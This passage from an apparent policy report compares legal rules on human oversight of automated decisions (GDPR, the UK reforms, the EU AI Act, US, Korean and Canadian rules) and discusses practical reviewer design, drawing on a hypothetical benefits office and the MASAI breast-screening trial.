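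The other restriction is that organisations may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests" for solely automated significant decisions. This legal basis covers purposes that the UK has approved in advance as in the public interest, and organisations that use it do not have to weigh those purposes against people's rights.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the outcome. Ministers can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. This power could give organisations certainty, but a minister could also use it to classify a weak form of review as meaningful.

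The rules for the police are similar but cover only adverse effects. Police forces can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that someone reconsiders the decision with meaningful involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is much looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, the decisions of the hurried benefits clerks who click "approve" without seeing the tax record would probably not count as entirely automated, because the clerks have an opportunity to accept them.

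### Five criteria for meaningful involvement

The clerks would do worse under the ordinary UK rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the new test in draft guidance that it updated on 31 March 2026, so the final wording could differ. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria, which it does not regard as exhaustive. A human should:

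- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Therefore, even if the clerks have the authority to refuse approval, that is not enough, because they cannot take into account data that they never see. The ICO contrasts two workplace cases, of which only the second has meaningful human involvement. In the first, software sets a factory worker's pay for each shift based on predicted productivity, and nobody reviews the result. In the second, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding whether to give a warning.

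The reviewer must apply the criteria to every decision about a person. Suppose the benefits office checks a random 500 of its 10,000 monthly claims. The ICO does not accept such spot checks as sufficient, because the other 9,500 receive no meaningful human involvement. Spot checks may be sensible for finding faults in the system, but those 9,500 claimants still need the four safeguards.

A person must also be involved before the office applies the decision. The engineers who built the system do not count, because they finished their work before the man made his claim. Nor does a clerk who only types in his details. The ICO also advises organisations to record how a person took part, the kind of evidence Uber could not produce in Amsterdam.

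The draft is less convincing on fixed rules. The ICO says a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it merely applies a rule that a human set earlier. Its example is a shop whose software rejects certain payment cards. A benefits office could similarly argue that its software only applies an income limit set by officials. But the man's claim failed because his income figure was out of date, and simple rules are as vulnerable to bad data as complex models. The office's argument would be weak if its system compared tax records with declared income and chose which to use, since that is an evaluation, but stronger if the system only checked a single figure against the limit.

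Failing the ICO's test has milder consequences than failing the equivalent test in the EU. A British company whose reviewers are found to be ineffective must provide four safeguards, while an EU company in the same position may have made unlawful decisions. The British approach therefore gives organisations less reason to pretend that a person decided. As with appeals in general, however, the safeguards mostly help people who use them.

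### Review rights in other laws

Some newer laws apply even when a decision wasn't *solely* automated. The EU's platform work directive, for example, gives workers rights against decisions that software either makes or supports, so a platform can't escape its duties under the directive by adding a human reviewer.

The EU's Digital Services Act allows social networks and similar platforms to use software to remove a post or suspend an account without any human involvement. But if the user complains through the platform's internal system, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The Act thus reserves human review for disputed decisions, which suits services that moderate far more posts than people could read.

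California's privacy regulator has made rules for businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These requirements overlap heavily with the ICO's criteria. People can opt out of the technology, but a business generally does not have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the result.

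| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Protection from the decision unless an exception applies, then human intervention |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, but allowed in most cases | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| Platform work directive | Taken or supported by automated systems on work platforms | An explanation, and a reasoned reply to a review request within two weeks |
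| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Online platforms' answers to users' complaints | A complaint decision supervised by qualified staff |
| California's rules | Significant decisions by businesses in areas such as lending, housing and jobs | An opt-out or, in many cases, a human appeal; existing users have until 1 January 2027 to comply |

Colorado's 2024 AI law, since revised, originally gave people a right to appeal adverse decisions in areas such as jobs and lending, with human review "if technically feasible". That condition is strange because human review usually depends more on staff and money than on technology.

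The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, but its article on oversight does not give the man a right to have a person review his case.

### One job application under EU and UK law

Suppose the man who lost his job in March applies to be a shift supervisor at a warehouse. The company receives 900 applications. Its software scores each one using the CV and a questionnaire, and overnight it rejects the 600 applicants who score below 60. He scores 57, mainly because of his months out of work.

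If the warehouse is in the EU, Article 22 applies, because nobody considered his application before the rejection went out and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. The company therefore needs an exception. No law authorises the rejection, and consent is doubtful because an applicant who refuses it may lose any chance of the job. The company would have to rely on the contract exception and show that automation was necessary. One recruiter could review 900 applications in 150 hours, or about four working weeks, at ten minutes each. That would be expensive but possible, so the company would struggle to show necessity under the current strict reading. It would have a much better case with 40,000 applications. The easier contract test that the Council discussed in April would help it even with 900.

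If no exception applies, the company has broken the law whether or not the man complains. If the contract exception applies, he can explain the gap in his CV, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. He can also ask how much the gap lowered his score.

If the warehouse is in the UK, the company may reject him automatically, provided it has a legal basis for using his data and the software uses no sensitive data. It must tell him about the decision and let him explain what happened in March, contest the result and obtain human intervention. If the software asked about his health and used his reply, the company would need to meet one of the stricter conditions, which a private employer might find difficult.

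Suppose a recruiter confirms all 600 rejections in half an hour, spending three seconds on each. This would almost certainly fail the ICO's criteria, and an EU court that followed the Amsterdam approach would be unlikely to count it as human involvement either. The man would then have the same rights as if no recruiter had been involved.

*SCHUFA* suggests that if another firm supplies the scores and the warehouse almost always follows them, the supplier has itself made an automated decision under EU law. British courts may consider that ruling, but it does not bind them, so in the UK the man would have a firmer claim against the warehouse than against the supplier.

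Finally, suppose the recruiter reads his application for ten minutes, looks at the score and the reasons for it, and turns him down because of the gap. Because a person made the decision, neither Article 22 nor its British replacement entitles him to another review, even if the recruiter was wrong. He can still ask for a copy of his data, and discrimination law still protects him.

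## What must the makers and users of high-risk systems do to make oversight possible?

The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations, and these begin long before anyone applies for housing support. The company that built the benefits system, which the Act calls the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it. The office that uses the system, called the deployer, must appoint people who are able to oversee it. Neither duty applies yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed both.

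The duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those used in a sensitive area listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit or public benefits, or as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. They also doubt that SCHUFA's credit scoring counts as an AI system under the Act, although it falls under data protection law. A benefits program that only applied fixed rules might not count as one either, but a program trained on ten years of past decisions would.

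### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 sets out the provider's duties in five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended in July 2026. The first requires providers to design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers both the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies, and misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a benefits office using housing scores to pick claimants for fraud checks. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

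Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider could program the software to hold doubtful refusals automatically, or write in the manual that the office should check them. Relying on the manual is cheaper for the provider but shifts the work to the office.

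The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the output
- interpret the output correctly, for example by seeing which income figure led to a refusal
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
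- intervene in its operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to look at every decision. Article 14 would allow the system to refuse claims by itself while a supervisor watched the results and could reverse or halt the refusals. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict those refusals as solely automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an organisation can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make solely automated decisions in the GDPR's sense, because the Court of Justice looks at how far the machine's output determined the result.

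The fifth paragraph is stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

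Much of the benefit of a second checker depends on the two people checking separately. If each misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second checker sees that the first has already said yes, the share they both miss could be much closer to one in ten.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. A separate provision still bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from earlier recordings.

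### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the deployer's main duty is that it must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Poland's employment advisers had the formal authority but lacked most of the rest.

Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff and resources, but they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

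Breaches of either article can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. In Italy, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 also introduces criminal penalties for failing to adopt required human oversight of high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

Providers can avoid these requirements, even for a system in a listed area, if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares or checks a person's work. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that merely "supports" them, and that nobody reviews the provider's judgement beforehand. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and draft Commission guidance would narrow it further. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), classification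 under the draft depends on the system's actual influence on the decision, so a hiring tool may still be high-risk even if a human formally decides.

### The 2026 delay

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026, while the proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The regulation changes when Article 14 applies but not its wording.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
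|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The case for delay is that companies could not know what compliance required. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities. Keeping the old dates would have raised costs without a matching benefit and risked different interpretations in different countries. This argument is reasonable for a provider that needs to know how to build an override function, but weaker for a deployer, which can tell without a European standard that its reviewers have two minutes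 per case.

The new dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if the standards are late again.

The regulation also narrows the duties in places. It moves machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never engages the emergency brake. It argues that the change leaves such systems without AI-specific rules for two years. The high-risk duties for products would not have applied until August 2027, so the change removes about a year of protection if the Commission finishes on time.

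The general duty to ensure that staff understand AI has become a duty to take measures to support their understanding. Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained, so the weaker wording mainly affects other staff.

### Systems that may never have to comply

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so the sixteen-month delay can exempt some systems for much longer. This was the main complaint of the critics interviewed before the final vote for *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the rule "a loophole" that rewards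 companies for selling their riskiest systems early.

The rule applies to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. A vendor that sells its first copy of an applicant-scoring program to a warehouse in November 2027 can sell the same version to new customers in 2031 without adding anything that Article 14 requires. The exemption also covers deployers, so those customers would have no duty under Article 26(2) to appoint competent overseers.

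The benefits office is better placed, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they were installed. But the man could apply for housing support three more times before then.

The original Act already contained this exemption, and the amendment extended it. The loophole may be smaller than critics fear, because vendors change their software often and a significant design change triggers the full duties. But the law firm COBALT points out that the regulation does not explain how big a change must be. Retraining the model on new data may or may not count. A vendor could even have a reason not to improve an old system's override screen, since the improvement might trigger the full duties.

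### How effective is effective enough?

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors overseers must catch. Its clause on automation bias is even vaguer. It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but does not directly require anyone to reduce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The drafting history barely explains why it names only automation bias. People who oversee AI have other biases too, including algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a program less than a person even when the program is more accurate. Naming only automation bias could push providers to encourage too many overrides. One possible justification is that lawmakers would rather have people wrongly reject a machine's advice than wrongly follow it. But wrongly rejecting advice can also harm people, such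 as a claimant whose correct approval is reversed by a nervous caseworker.

Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and whether reviewers answer for the outcome, all of which psychologists link to automation bias. Only the provider's article mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) as giving deployers a matching duty, which is plausible, but no court has confirmed it yet.

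Making the caseworker aware of automation bias may also do little to reduce it. A provider could show the caseworker a banner about the bias each morning and claim to have met its duty. Halving the caseworker's queue might reduce the bias far more without making anyone aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the article requires *effective* oversight, providers must take measures that make the bias less likely. If a court disagrees, the banner may be enough to comply.

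Enforcement would be hard on either reading. One wrongly approved refusal doesn't prove automation bias, because the caseworker might have made the same mistake without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the training materials or check the logs for decisions made implausibly fast.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. In one example, a provider of hiring software treats selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer's overseer may disagree, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. European courts have mostly judged discrimination by context rather than by a fixed ratio. If the overseer lets the list stand,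 it is unclear whether oversight has failed.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been trained and warned about over-reliance, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick, but an office can pass even if nobody there catches bad outputs. The alternative is to test the overseers by having them monitor the system for a set period and recording whether they notice and correct bad outputs.

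In such a test, the benefits office might hide 40 wrong refusals among ordinary claims. Suppose the caseworkers catch 26, or 65%. With so few cases, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. To measure how much of the failure is automation bias, the office would also need a second group of caseworkers to decide the same claims without seeing the system's answer. If that group wrongly refused ten of the 40, then ten of the first group's 14 misses might be due to hard cases. The office would also have to count correct decisions that the caseworkers wrongly changed, and perhaps repeat the test after each major software update.

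That is a lot of work for one system, and it would still leave open whether 65% is enough. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by testing people when a checklist gives unclear results. They warn that without concrete standards, small firms may avoid AI for fear of breaking the law, and almost any arrangement could pass as compliant because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. It would be sensible to use a checklist for the paperwork and a test for systems that can deprive people of their home or income.

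### The unfinished European standard

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for turning "effective" into something testable. Once the Commission approves one of their harmonised standards and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission confirmed this in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

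The first harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has since published its reference. This gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but they have no equivalent for Article 14, which covers human oversight.

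The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, released it for comment on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. Providers would have to consider how quickly a person must react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible or the overseer is overloaded. Other clauses cover when providers may leave oversight measures to the deployer, and the independence of people who check biometric matches.

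The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, so it requires more than a warning banner. The amount of testing required by the final version, and who must do it, will probably matter more to claimants than the wording of the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier wanted standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements would change with the evidence, and they wanted these duties to bind deployers too. But BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. That leaves much of what deployers must do to Article 26, which requires them to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

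Until the standard is ready, organisations can use interim advice such as the guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), or the draft international guidance in DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Neither gives a presumption of compliance.

How much protection a claimant should have is partly a political choice, so leaving it to standards bodies makes the decision less democratic. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to address the secrecy of the process with the bodies that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

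### The United States and South Korea

The US rules bind federal agencies, not companies. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having someone sign off.

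Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Article 14 does not offer the man such a review or appeal. But qualifications weaken these requirements. The memorandum does not fix how much oversight is suitable, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system. The memorandum also dropped a 2024 rule that agencies should, where practicable, let people opt out in favour of a human.

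South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's law more closely. It applies to high-impact AI in listed areas, including hiring, loans, health care and eligibility for public services. Operators must have people manage and supervise the system. They must also have a risk management plan and a plan to protect users, and must explain the main criteria behind the system's results as far as technically possible. The Act has much less detail than Article 14 on what supervisors must be able to do. Its fines are also small, at most 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

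### Canada's impact levels

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which has bound most federal departments since 2019, specifies when a person must make the decision, which the EU, US and Korean rules leave to the organisation. A department fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely impact of a decision | Share of maximum score | Who may decide |
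|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Up to 25% | The system alone |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system alone |
| III | High, hard to reverse and continuing | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision |

If the benefits office were a Canadian federal department, its system would most likely belong at level III. Although the office can reverse the refusal itself within weeks, which points to level II, a tenant who loses his home in the meantime does not get it back when the money arrives. People who claim housing support rarely have savings to cover the gap.

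At level III, the system could recommend an outcome on each of the 10,000 monthly claims, but a caseworker would have to make every final decision, even on easy approvals. To avoid delaying easy approvals, the office might apply to have approvals assessed as a separate, lower-impact system and keep caseworkers for refusals, where a mistake does the most harm.

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision in some cases. This rule is clearer than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but it is also easier to satisfy without meaningful oversight, since hurried clerks who click "approve" formally meet it. The directive requires staff training, but its impact levels do not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

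The questionnaire also deducts 15% from a system's impact score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, such as consultation and data checks. A benefits system that scores 56% would drop to about 48%, and so from level III to level II, where it may refuse claims with no person involved. Good safeguards make wrong refusals less likely, which is the argument for the deduction, but they do not make a wrong refusal less serious for the person refused.

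## How is oversight organised from day to day?

Deployers must by law appoint competent overseers, but they decide most of how the oversight is organised. An organisation has to list the decisions its system makes and the harm each can do, choose which cases a person sees, appoint and train reviewers, and design what they see and when. It must then let reviewers override the system without penalty, record their reasons, use the errors they find to improve the system, and rehearse shutting the system down. The order matters, because an organisation can't choose cases sensibly until it has ranked the harms, and it doesn't know how many reviewers to hire until it has chosen the cases.

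### Listing decisions and harms

The list should include steps that nobody thinks of as decisions. Suppose the benefits system also writes to claimants to ask for missing payslips, and closes a claim if no reply arrives within fourteen days. Closing a claim has the same effect on the tenant as refusing it, but the closure wouldn't count towards the refusal rate. For each decision, the office should note who could be hurt, how badly, how soon, and whether it could repair the damage. The office can usually recover a wrong payment over several months, but someone wrongly refused can lose their home within weeks.

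The office also needs to know how the system tends to fail. Gaube and colleagues offer a template that lists a system's known weaknesses, the signals that would reveal them and the people who should act. In their hiring example, software scores applicants from transcripts of recorded interviews. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower applicants' scores. A tool therefore warns the hiring manager of poor audio and transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. Filling in the template also exposed a risk that two people with formal oversight duties would each leave the job to the other. These worked examples show that the template can expose problems on paper, but not that it reduces harm in use.

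### Twenty-four reviewers or three

Reviewing every claim takes 3,333 hours a month at 20 minutes each. About 22 caseworkers could do this if each spent 150 hours a month reviewing, but the office needs 24 if leave, training and meetings reduce that to 140. The hours and staff needed fall quickly under selective review, where the office sends only some cases to a person.

| What caseworkers review | Claims a month | Hours | Caseworkers |
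|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 10,000 | 3,333 | 24 |
| Every refusal | 3,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| A selected tenth | 1,000 | 333 | 3 |

Three caseworkers have 420 hours between them, so the last option leaves 87 hours for second opinions and discussion of difficult cases. That option doesn't include time for appeals. If one in ten refused claimants appeals and each appeal takes 40 minutes, the office needs another 200 hours, or two more people.

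Selective review also has a legal cost, since the 9,000 claims that nobody reviews still count as solely automated decisions.

Reviewing only some refusals can be more accurate as well as cheaper than reviewing them all, if the office is good at picking out the ones likely to be wrong. Suppose 150 of 3,000 refusals are wrong, and caseworkers reverse two-thirds of the wrong refusals they review and 4% of the right ones. If they review all 3,000, the number of wrong decisions rises to 164. If they review 600 that include 90 of the wrong ones, they correct 60 and wrongly reverse about 20, which leaves about 110 wrong decisions. A random selection of 600 would include only about 30 wrong refusals, and reviewing it would slightly increase the number of wrong decisions.

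### Which cases should a person see?

An office can choose cases by uncertainty, by stakes or at random, and each method misses something.

- *Uncertainty.* The system passes on claims that it finds hard to classify, such as those just above the income limit. This finds borderline cases but misses confident mistakes. The man who lost his job in March has a tax record that shows a salary well above the limit, so the system refuses him without hesitation. A name-matching fault that gives someone a stranger's salary looks equally certain.
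- *Stakes.* The office reviews decisions that could do the most damage, such as refusals of households with children. This misses small errors that affect many people, such as a rounding fault that takes five euros from every payment. It also misses damage that the office has no data on. If the form doesn't ask about rent arrears, the system can't tell that a claimant is a week from eviction.
- *Random sampling.* Every claim has the same chance of review, so the office gets a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong, including in cases where it is confident. But a random tenth of all claims would contain only about 15 of the 150 wrong refusals. If a rare fault affects ten claims a month, there is roughly a one in three chance that the sample contains none of them.

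A sensible office would combine them. It could use 400 of its 1,000 reviews for uncertain claims, 400 for high-stakes ones and 200 for a random sample of refusals. If caseworkers find ten errors in those 200, the best estimate is that 5% of refusals are wrong, though the true figure could plausibly be between about 2.5% and 9%. Six months of samples would narrow this range to about 4–6%. The office would have to sample approvals too to learn about wrong payments.

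Reviewers should not choose all the cases they check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each group had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer if they read them all. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's typical mistakes, checking borderline grades, or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two strategies are reasonable, but there is no reason to expect the worst errors to be in the tests that are easy and enjoyable to grade.

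### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence on selective review comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan.

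*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
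|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But the trial's main test was how many cancers screening missed, which researchers measured by counting interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear result, either before the next round or within two years.

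*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to check that AI support did not raise this rate by more than 20%, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 18%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was 11 cases, which could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that AI-supported screening detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%. Many Swedish regions have already started to adopt the method.

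MASAI changed both the number of readers and the help they got from the software's marks, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from selection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar but less rigorous evidence from Denmark's national programme, where AI support cut the reading workload by about a third while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings.

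The trial also hints that a risk score might miss some invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists with AI support found 31 of these cancers, while those without it found 40. This was the only major type for which the AI group did worse. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap, and an earlier study did not find that lobular cancers get lower scores. But a screening programme that relies on scores should keep checking whether it is missing these cancers.

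A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, which is the most important fact for the benefits office. The saving came from dropping the second reader for most scans. If the office copied the procedure, one caseworker would review every claim and a second would review the riskiest 7.2%, which would take 26 people. The trial therefore doesn't show that it is safe to leave 9,000 claims a month with no reviewer. The office needs its own evidence for that, and the random sample is the cheapest way to get it.

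### Appointing and training reviewers

MASAI also depended on experienced radiologists. Of the 16, 11 read more than 5,000 scans a year and 14 had over five years' experience. An office that replaces 24 caseworkers with three should keep some who have decided many claims themselves, because new recruits may never have seen what an ordinary correct claim looks like.

Even experienced reviewers can lose their skill if they stop doing the work they oversee. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that regulation can guarantee that a person can intervene, but not that they can still tell when intervention is needed. Gaube and colleagues list several causes of this loss of skill, including less practice and missing feedback, and call for deliberate investment in training. The benefits office could use its 200 random refusals as training by having caseworkers decide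 them without seeing the system's answer. The caseworkers would stay in practice, and the office could estimate the error rate without the system's answers influencing their decisions.

Training should also cover the system's specific weaknesses. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is less useful to a caseworker than knowing that the tax data are up to a year old and that the system mixes up people who share a name and a birth year.

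### What reviewers see, and when

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals, which can fail in three ways. The caseworker may not have the relevant information, may not notice it, or may misread it. For example, the screen might leave out the man's dismissal letter, hide it behind four other documents, or show only a code for "income mismatch" that could mean several things. More explanation from the system doesn't reliably help, because people can read it without understanding the case any better.

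Reviewers' judgements also depend on when they see the system's answer. In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but the software hid its marks until they had finished their own reading. The researchers showed the score early so that radiologists would look harder at high-risk scans and be slower to flag low-risk ones. This helps if the score is accurate, but a misleading score would make radiologists more likely to err.

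*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI, but both must still read every scan.

As a middle course, the benefits office could have the caseworker read the application, the tax record and any letters, and enter a provisional decision before seeing the system's decision and the reasons for it. If the two decisions differed, the caseworker would look at the case again. This would take longer than confirming an answer already on the screen, so the office should measure whether 20 minutes is still enough.

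### Keeping reviewers interested

Oversight can be dull, and bored reviewers miss things. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also did not know whether their comments changed anything.

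In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface. The tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. Some had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels, and the page brought this into the official system. They valued replies to their comments but wanted them more often. The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments, but the tutors still doubted that their work had much effect. Only eight people used the new interface, for about three weeks, so the trial can't prove which features work. Still, a caseworker who has to read 333 similar claims each month would probably recognise the tutors' complaints.

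The tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, which conflicts with good sampling. The benefits office could decide which claims must be reviewed, but let caseworkers choose the order of their queue or which type of claim to specialise in for a week.

The tutors also lacked a fully settled standard for how the assistant should behave, which no interface could provide. One tutor criticised something in one conversation and took the opposite view in another. The study concludes that whoever is responsible for the system has to set this standard, because otherwise the choice falls to whichever reviewer opens the conversation. In the benefits office, a manager should therefore decide what counts as proof of a lost job before caseworkers start overriding refusals on that ground.

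### Overrides, reasons and corrections

Permission to override an automated decision has little effect if reviewers are penalised for using it. Suppose a caseworker can review a claim in 20 minutes, so managers set a target of 21 claims per seven-hour day. Agreeing with an automated refusal takes one click, while overriding it takes a call to the claimant's former employer and a long form. A caseworker who overrides three refusals a day will miss the target, even if all three overrides are right. The office could remove this penalty by allowing extra time for overrides and requiring a short reason whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees.

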